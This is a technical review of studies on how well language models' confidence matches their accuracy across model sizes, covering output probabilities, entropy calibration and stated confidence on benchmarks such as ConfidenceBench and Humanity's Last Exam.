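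The results for the largest LLaMA are less reliable. Liu and colleagues compressed only this model to lower numerical precision, so its results reflect compression as well as size. On TriviaQA, the more confident half of its answers was right 46.2% of the time, compared with 56.4% for the 13 billion parameter version, so higher accuracy can't explain its very low ECE there. Compression may have contributed to it. On QAMPARI, its ECE and Brier score are identical to Vicuna's, which may be a copying error.

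The tests also differ in subject and in how the researchers judged correctness, so they can't show that length itself weakens the trend. The way confidence was measured may have weakened it. Larger models are better at predicting ordinary words, which could raise their confidence in a long claim whether or not it is true.

Vicuna, which is LLaMA 13B further trained on user conversations, had a higher ECE than LLaMA 13B on seven of the eight tests. This increase is larger and more consistent than any effect of model size in the table.

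### Why GPT2-XL scored so well

GPT2-XL had a lower ECE than the 30 billion parameter LLaMA on four of the five tests given to both models. The exception was TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT2-XL is better calibrated than the larger models, although it is much less accurate.

The model's ECE was low mostly because it was usually wrong and had little confidence in its answers. On Natural Questions, even the more confident half of its answers was right only 6.2% of the time. With an ECE of 0.045, its average confidence can't have been much above 10%.

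GPT2-XL also had the lower Brier score on all five tests, but this doesn't prove it was better calibrated. A model that is usually wrong can get a low score just by having low confidence, as Anthropic's smaller models did on programming problems. In the formula from Yang and colleagues, the score even gets worse as accuracy rises if confidence stays fixed below 0.5.

The baseline a(1 − a), where a is accuracy, again allows a fairer comparison. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, express the improvement over it as the Brier skill score:

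skill = (baseline − Brier score) / baseline.

A perfect model has a skill of 1, and a model that does no better than the baseline has a skill of 0.

Liu and colleagues report each model's accuracy on the more confident half of its answers, but not its overall accuracy. If the less confident half was no more accurate, overall accuracy lies between half the reported figure and the full figure, which gives a range for the baseline.

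| Test | GPT2-XL, accuracy of confident half | GPT2-XL, Brier score | GPT2-XL, baseline | LLaMA 30B, accuracy of confident half | LLaMA 30B, Brier score | LLaMA 30B, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 6.2% | 0.055 | 0.030–0.058 | 46.6% | 0.192 | 0.179–0.249 |
| SciQ | 25.8% | 0.137 | 0.112–0.191 | 87.4% | 0.186 | 0.110–0.250 |
| TriviaQA | 10.0% | 0.069 | 0.048–0.090 | 46.2% | 0.174 | 0.178–0.249 |
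| TruthfulQA | 18.6% | 0.118 | 0.084–0.151 | 43.3% | 0.235 | 0.170–0.246 |
| WikiQA | 9.9% | 0.125 | 0.047–0.089 | 26.4% | 0.182 | 0.115–0.194 |

Only two comparisons with the baseline are clear. GPT2-XL did worse on WikiQA, with a skill of −0.40 at best, and LLaMA did at least slightly better on TriviaQA. In the other comparisons, the Brier score falls inside the range, so it doesn't show whether the model's confidence was useful. GPT2-XL's lower Brier scores are therefore not good evidence that it was better at judging its answers.

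### Later tests of long answers

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) also tested calibration claim by claim, using tuned models from three families. It suggests that the effect of size depends on how confidence is measured. In one method, the model writes several more responses to the same prompt, and its confidence in a claim is the share of those responses that support it. In the other, the model rates its confidence in the claim from 0 to 10. The table shows ECE on biographies.

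| Family and sizes (parameters) | Agreement between responses | Rating by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion | 0.100 → 0.100 | 0.268 → 0.106 |
| Mistral, 7 billion and 8×7 billion | 0.137 → 0.123 | 0.445 → 0.153 |
| Qwen2, 7 and 72 billion | 0.109 → 0.112 | 0.415 → 0.114 |

Size made little difference to calibration when confidence came from agreement, but the larger models' ratings were much better calibrated. On LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, the calibration of the ratings improved with size only in Mistral. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the smaller models already had an ECE of 0.035, and the larger models' ECE was slightly higher.

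The agreement method can underrate true but minor facts because it counts a response that doesn't mention a claim as evidence against it. A true fact that appears in 3 of 10 biographies, for example, gets a confidence of 0.3. But leaving out the responses that don't mention the claim made calibration worse, raising the ECE of the smaller Llama 3 from 0.100 to 0.374.

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested up to 20 open models on scientific and mathematical questions. Average answer length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic problems to 2,403 on expert-level science questions. Of four confidence measures, only agreement between the final answers of repeated samples was well calibrated.

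Müller and colleagues also measured the probabilities that models gave to lettered answers after reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all their probability on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 divided it more evenly and were better calibrated. The models differed by developer rather than by size. The researchers suspect that training methods explain the differences, but they had no access to the details of the training.

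### Entropy calibration

A claim near the end of a long answer follows text that the model has already written, including any mistakes in it. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied how a model's uncertainty changes as it continues from its own text. They compared two averages:

- **Entropy, H,** is the average of −log p over the tokens of text that the model generates.
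- **Log loss, L,** is the average of −log p over the tokens of text that people wrote.

In both, p is the probability that the model gives to a token after seeing the text before it. The difference is the calibration error:

entropy calibration error = |H − L|.

Suppose a model always chooses between two words, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, its entropy is 0.50. If people also use the first word 80% of the time, the model's log loss is 0.50 and the error is zero. If people use it only 60% of the time, the log loss is 0.78, so the model is overconfident. If people use it 95% of the time, the log loss is 0.29 and the model is underconfident.

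Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced this comparison in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* and found that models became too uncertain when they generated long texts. GPT-2's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 23.7 equally likely words on human text and 61.2 on its own text. Taking logarithms gives a log loss of 3.17 and an entropy of 4.11, for an error of about 0.95.

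The usual explanation is that small errors build up. In training, a model always continues text that people wrote. When it generates text, it may produce an odd word, and the text it has to continue is then unlike its training text. This makes its next prediction less certain and another odd word more likely.

### Why more scale might help only slowly

Cao and colleagues first analysed a much simpler model, which goes off track as soon as it generates a word that it saw only once in training. If this happens with a small probability q at each step and adds C to the entropy of every later step, the entropy at step t is approximately

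H₀ + q × t × C,

where H₀ is the entropy at the start. With q at 0.001 and C at 2, entropy is about 0.2 higher after 100 steps.

More training text lowers q at a rate that depends on how common rare words are. Suppose the frequency of the word ranked i is proportional to 1/i^α. Then q is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training text. In ordinary language α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and q falls slowly. Additional text repeats some rare words, but it also introduces new words that appear only once.

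The researchers estimated α from word frequencies in three datasets. α was 0.918 for WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles), 1.114 for WritingPrompts (stories from Reddit) and 1.5 for CodeContests (solutions to programming problems). For these values, the formula predicts exponents of +0.089, −0.10 and −0.33. A negative exponent means the error falls with scale, so the theory predicts little change on text and a moderate improvement on code.

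### What happened in real models

The experiments covered 19 base models from four families:

- Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters
- Llama 3, with 1 to 70 billion
- Llama 2, with 7 to 70 billion
- Pythia, with 410 million to 12 billion.

The researchers had each model continue 5,000 examples from each dataset. For each example, they gave the model 128 tokens of human text, plus the story prompt or programming problem if there was one, and limited the sample to 1,024 tokens. They then fitted a line to the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of model size. The slope of this line is the exponent.

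| Families | Exponent on the two text datasets | Exponent on code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Pythia | about 0.0 | about −0.2 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |

In all four families, the error fell faster with size on code than on text. On text, the exponent was about zero in the two older families, so size made almost no difference, and slightly negative in the two newer ones, so the error fell slightly as models grew. As the models generated human-like text, entropy rose at similar rates in small and large models.

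An exponent of s means that the error is proportional to size to the power s. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore requires multiplying the size by 10^(1/|s|):

| Exponent | Increase in scale for a tenfold fall in error |
|---|---|
| −0.10 | 10 billion times |
| −0.13 | about 50 million times |
| −0.20 | 100,000 times |
| −0.33 | about 1,000 times |
| −0.35 | about 700 times |

Nobody could build a model 50 million times as large as today's, so this extrapolation mainly shows how slow the improvement is. Within the tested range, the largest Qwen2.5 model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. With an exponent of −0.13, its error on text would be about half the smallest model's, and with −0.35, its error on code would be less than a fifth of the smallest model's.

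The match between theory and experiment is encouraging but rests on only three datasets, two of which have similar word frequencies. The theory is also about the amount of training text, so applying it to model size assumes that developers increase both in proportion. The Pythia models don't fit that assumption because they were all trained on the same text.

Cao and colleagues suggest that the newer families improve faster because their developers changed the mix of training data, especially by adding a late stage with higher-quality, less varied text. But only Pythia's training details are public, so the researchers can't separate the effects of model size, amount of data and type of data.

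Two other methods, lowering the temperature and tuning the model, generally reduced the excess entropy in these tests. But they also raised the log loss, which means that the models covered less of the variety in human writing. The largest tuned Qwen2.5 models had too little entropy. Tuning appeared to make Llama 3 models worse, but the researchers suspect a fault in how their software handled those models' tokens.

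### How entropy calibration differs from calibration on questions

Entropy calibration compares a model's uncertainty with how well it predicts human writing. It doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so a model could have an error of zero while stating falsehoods in a convincingly human style.

Entropy calibration is also a weaker requirement in one respect, because it compares only two overall averages, while ECE compares confidence with accuracy separately at each level of confidence. A model that is too certain in some passages and too uncertain in others can therefore still have an entropy calibration error of zero. This is like checking only whether a model's average confidence on a set of questions equals its overall accuracy.

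Generating long text is more demanding in another respect, because the model has to stay calibrated while continuing its own text. Zhu and colleagues found that Pythia models of all sizes had low ECE when predicting single tokens in human text. Cao and colleagues found that entropy was close to log loss at the start of a text and rose above it later. Models of any size can therefore be well calibrated when predicting the next word and still drift over hundreds of words. They have little chance to drift in an answer of two or three words.

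## Confidence that models state in numbers or words

Many commercial developers don't provide output probabilities. Researchers can instead estimate a model's confidence by sampling repeatedly, which can take 50 replies per question, or by asking the model to state its confidence, which takes one.

Stated confidence also seemed better calibrated than output probabilities in early chat models. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five tuned models on TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA. They asked for either one answer with a probability or four guesses with a probability for each. Most of the models did not provide output probabilities, so the researchers estimated these by asking each question 10 times and measuring how often the most common answer appeared. The table shows ECE averaged over the three tests.

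| Model | Share of 10 samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4 | 0.247 | 0.192 | 0.098 |
| Claude 1 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.199 |
| Claude 2 | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.131 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.135 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and test with one guess, and in 14 with four guesses. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding from psychology that people are less overconfident after they consider alternatives.

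Later studies did not find a general advantage for stated confidence over output probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tested open models and found that the tuned models had an average ECE of 0.287 for stated confidence and 0.286 for output probabilities. The base models did worse with stated confidence (0.191) than with output probabilities (0.13 to 0.14). Kim and Kang found that the text before an answer could change which measure was better calibrated. The 2023 result is therefore best read as a finding about a few chat models of that time.

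### Confidence that stays high as models grow

The clearest test of how model size affects stated confidence is *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, August 2026), which covered 11 tuned models from three families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The test used 1,271 school science questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 questions from TruthfulQA, all multiple-choice. Each model answered with a letter and gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100.

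In the copy of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the correct option always came first, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing. The table shows the results, with ECE calculated using ten equal-width bins.

| Model | Accuracy, ARC | ECE, ARC | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | ECE, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 22.4% | 0.631 |
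| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 42.9% | 0.412 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 59.0% | 0.389 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 69.2% | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 78.5% | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26.4% | 0.546 | 24.8% | 0.539 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 63.5% | 0.240 | 41.6% | 0.425 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 75.8% | 0.164 | 50.7% | 0.401 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 25.5% | 0.687 | 23.7% | 0.675 |
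| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 72.6% | 0.224 | 41.2% | 0.541 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 89.2% | 0.068 | 67.1% | 0.262 |

Accuracy rose with every increase in model size, and ECE fell with every increase but one. The exception was the step from the 1.5 billion to the 3 billion parameter Qwen2.5 on ARC. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. Shen concludes that the larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards a fixed level of confidence, not because they expressed more doubt.

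The table supports this conclusion. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On ARC, average confidence is therefore about 0.83 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.94 for the largest, while accuracy rose by 58 percentage points. The small rise in confidence alone would have made calibration worse, so higher accuracy accounts for all of the improvement. The exception is the step from 1.5 billion to 3 billion parameters, where calibration worsened because average confidence rose by about 10 points and accuracy by only 8.5.

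The prompt doesn't seem to be the cause. Shen repeated the TruthfulQA test on three models with different wording, and their median confidence stayed between 0.90 and 0.95, although their accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%.

One possible cause is the way developers score models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". This is a better explanation of why models guess than of the confidence numbers they state. The tests by Leng and colleagues are more direct evidence about those numbers, because they found that reward models preferred responses with high confidence scores.

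In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC rose from 0.522 in the smallest model to 0.655 in the largest on ARC, and from 0.477 to 0.629 on TruthfulQA. In Llama, AUROC stayed close to 0.5 at every size. The largest Gemma model reached 0.640 on TruthfulQA but only 0.509 on ARC, where it was right 89% of the time.

### The same confidence on easier and harder questions

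Every model except the smallest Llama and the smallest Gemma had a higher ECE on TruthfulQA than on ARC. The wrong options in TruthfulQA are common misconceptions, and they lowered accuracy without lowering confidence much. The 4 billion parameter Gemma model answered 72.6% of the ARC questions and 41.2% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 0.95 on both benchmarks.

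A temperature that corrects a model's confidence on one test can fail on another. For the 7 billion parameter Qwen2.5, the best temperature was 0.97 on ARC, where its confidence needed almost no change, but 8.94 on TruthfulQA. In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, by contrast, a single temperature largely corrected the output probabilities of its RLHF models on three evaluations.

For some small models, no temperature can work. A stated confidence of c covers only two outcomes, right and wrong, so temperature scaling divides the log-odds by the temperature T:

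log(c′ / (1 − c′)) = log(c / (1 − c)) / T.

Temperature scaling can lower a confidence of 0.95 to 0.57 at a temperature of 10 and 0.51 at 100, but never below 0.5. If a model's confidence is always above 0.5 and it is right less than half of the time, its ECE must stay above 0.5 minus its accuracy. The smallest Qwen2.5 model answered 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, so its limit is 0.276. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 0.631 to 0.283, just above that limit.

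Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, can move confidence below 0.5. It lowered the same model's ECE to 0.060. But it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the scores don't get any better at separating correct answers from mistakes. The smallest Gemma model's ECE on ARC fell from 0.687 to 0.030, while its AUROC stayed at 0.516, barely better than chance.

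Shen also tested whether a user could accept only answers above some confidence threshold and be 95% sure that no more than a fifth of them were wrong. This was possible in only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and test, all with the two largest Qwen2.5 models. It was never possible when the limit was a tenth. Part of the reason is that Shen used only 200 questions to set each threshold. The largest Qwen2.5 model got 8.2% of the ARC test questions wrong, but 200 questions were too few to be 95% sure that its error rate was below 10%.

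These results cover small models in compressed form, so they don't show what happens above 14 billion parameters.

### Agreement between stated confidence and output probabilities

A model might state high confidence in every answer even though its output probabilities vary. An August 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with output probabilities in 30 base and tuned models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers calculated how closely these ratings correlated with the output probabilities across the questions in each task. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

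The average correlation was only 0.135. Among base models, it tended to rise with size. Smaller base models often gave 8 or 10 whatever the question, while larger ones used a wider range of numbers. Among tuned models, the correlation levelled off or fell as size increased.

The levelling off doesn't necessarily mean that larger tuned models are worse at reporting their confidence. Their output probabilities were often close to 1 on nearly every question, so there was little variation for the stated numbers to match. Close agreement between the two doesn't imply good calibration either, because both can be too high.

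Zhang and colleagues provide only charts of how ECE changed with size. They note that ECE could fall in tuned models as accuracy improved, even when agreement did not improve, which fits Shen's explanation. In base models, ECE did not always improve when agreement did. Average ECE also differed substantially between families, at 0.261 for LLaMA, 0.219 for Mistral and 0.186 for Qwen.

The prompts may explain part of the gap between base and tuned models. The prompts for base models included two solved examples with middling confidence scores, either 5 and 6 or 4 and 5, which the models may have copied. The prompts for tuned models included only a format example with a score of 2.

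Small changes in the prompt's tone also affected stated confidence. In three models, the average rose from 8.43 to 8.81 when the prompt began with praise, and to 8.61 when it began with criticism, such as a complaint that the last answer was full of mistakes. Both changes roughly halved the correlation between stated confidence and output probabilities.

### ConfidenceBench

Commercial models are much larger than the ones Shen tested, and some of them state more varied confidence. In July 2026, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, published results for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 private four-option questions in four equal groups:

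- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns a mug over
- calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer
- exact words from well-known books
- facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100. The table shows the averages. The last column is the Brier skill score, calculated from the published figures. A score of 0 means the model did no better than if it had stated its overall accuracy as the probability for every question.

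| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.28 |
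| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | −0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.36 |

Five of the models had a worse Brier score than 0.1875, the average for random guessing with a confidence of 25%. A model can score worse than this and still give far more useful answers than random guessing. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always gives a confidence of 70% scores 0.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in almost exactly this position. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored clearly worse than it would have by always giving its own accuracy as its confidence.

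Newer models usually did better than older ones of the same type. The Brier score fell with each new version of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, and it halved between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. However, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score of all, despite being newer than both Gemini 2.5 models.

Higher accuracy can't explain all of the progress. Claude Opus 4.6 was only 1.5 points more accurate than Opus 4.5, but its ECE was half as high and its Brier score was 0.046 lower. If confidence had stayed the same, the extra accuracy would have lowered the Brier score by at most 0.015. Opus 4.6 also used the whole range of probabilities, and its answers were right more often when its confidence was higher. Stated confidence can therefore improve between versions in a way it did not between the model sizes in Shen's study.

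ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that the larger model of each generation consistently had a lower Brier score. The exception is GPT-5 Low, which scored slightly worse than the smaller Mini and Nano, though by less than its scores varied between runs. ECE shows a less regular pattern. In the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 generations, the smaller model had the lower ECE. After adjusting for accuracy, the larger Claude models still did better than the smaller ones, but GPT-5 Standard, Mini and Nano had nearly identical skill scores.

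Refusals complicate the comparison within GPT-5 because the benchmark scores each one as a random answer with 25% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated on average. Nano refused or gave an unusable answer 18.7% of the time, compared with about 4% for Standard. Most refusals were about words from books, and the models often cited copyright.

The benchmark is also small. One volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, close to the best models, but one person's score is weak evidence about people in general.

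### Very hard tests

A model that did well on ConfidenceBench can look badly calibrated on harder questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks models on 2,500 expert-level questions and also publishes their calibration error. The models state their confidence, and the error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = √(Σ (n / N) × (accuracy − average confidence)²).

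The sum runs over bins, as in ECE, and the leaderboard expresses the error in percentage points.

If a model's stated confidence stays near 90% but it gets only 8% of the questions right, its calibration error is about 82 percentage points. A high error on a very hard test therefore shows that the model did not lower its confidence enough to match the difficulty, but not that it would be equally overconfident on ordinary questions.

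The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale's figures for 1 May 2026. The table's last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which is the highest average confidence each model could have had.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
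| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 (Z.ai) | 8.3% | 79 | 87% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77 | 82% |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 4.4% | 80 | 84% |

Accuracy ranges from 4% to 46%, but the figures in the last column are all between 82% and 97%. Models of very different ability would produce this pattern if they stated similar levels of confidence. If the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same at every level of confidence, the last column gives each model's actual average confidence.

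Scale's leaderboard has since changed. In the version with an update note dated 17 September 2026, the most accurate model was right on 54.8% of the questions and had a calibration error of 39. The second most accurate was right on 46.5% and had an error of 20, so its average confidence was at most 66.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same accuracy as the second model but an error of 51. So accuracy doesn't fully determine calibration error, and at least one highly ranked model was much more cautious than the others.

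Calibration error has also fallen less over time than the gain in accuracy would predict if confidence had stayed the same. On 7 August 2025, the top model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50. *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) identifies this model as GPT-5. By September 2026, the top accuracy had risen by more than 29 points, but the top model's calibration error was only 11 points lower. The newer model must have been more confident than GPT-5, or its errors must have been more uneven.

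Claude Opus 4.6's measured calibration differed greatly between two tests. Its ECE on ConfidenceBench was 0.069, or about 7 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, its calibration error was 46 and its accuracy was 34.4%, according to an earlier version of the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*.

The way the organisers chose the questions probably contributes to the high errors. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed on it, so questions that look easy to a model but aren't were more likely to be included. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, in which case a model that gives the right answer with high confidence is marked as overconfident. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers were wrong, and the organisers partly replicated its findings.

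Low accuracy is becoming less of a problem for the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions, released in September 2026. A model with that accuracy would have a calibration error of only about 20 percentage points even if it were certain of every answer.

### The newest closed models and the limits of testing them

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested stated confidence in more recent commercial models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six developers on questions that required them to find evidence. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more, its confidence averaged about 98, but it was right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same range but became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

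The other study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), asked six models to identify the author of an answer by age. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the model was right or higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly and consistently between models, so stated confidence was a better indication of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. The task is unusual, however, and models may judge their answers better on factual questions.

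Neither study can show whether size affects calibration, since developers of closed models rarely disclose parameter counts. Product names are a rough substitute within one developer's range. For example, ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe GPT-5 Mini and Nano as smaller than GPT-5. But the names only rank models by size, so researchers can't calculate how much calibration changes when a model doubles in size. They also can't tell whether a model is sparse, or whether the smaller version was trained differently.

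The amount of reasoning also complicates comparisons between model sizes. GPT-5 High, Standard and Low are the same model with different reasoning settings, yet the Brier score fell from 0.141 on Low to 0.117 on Standard. That drop of 0.024 is larger than the 0.016 difference between Standard and Nano.
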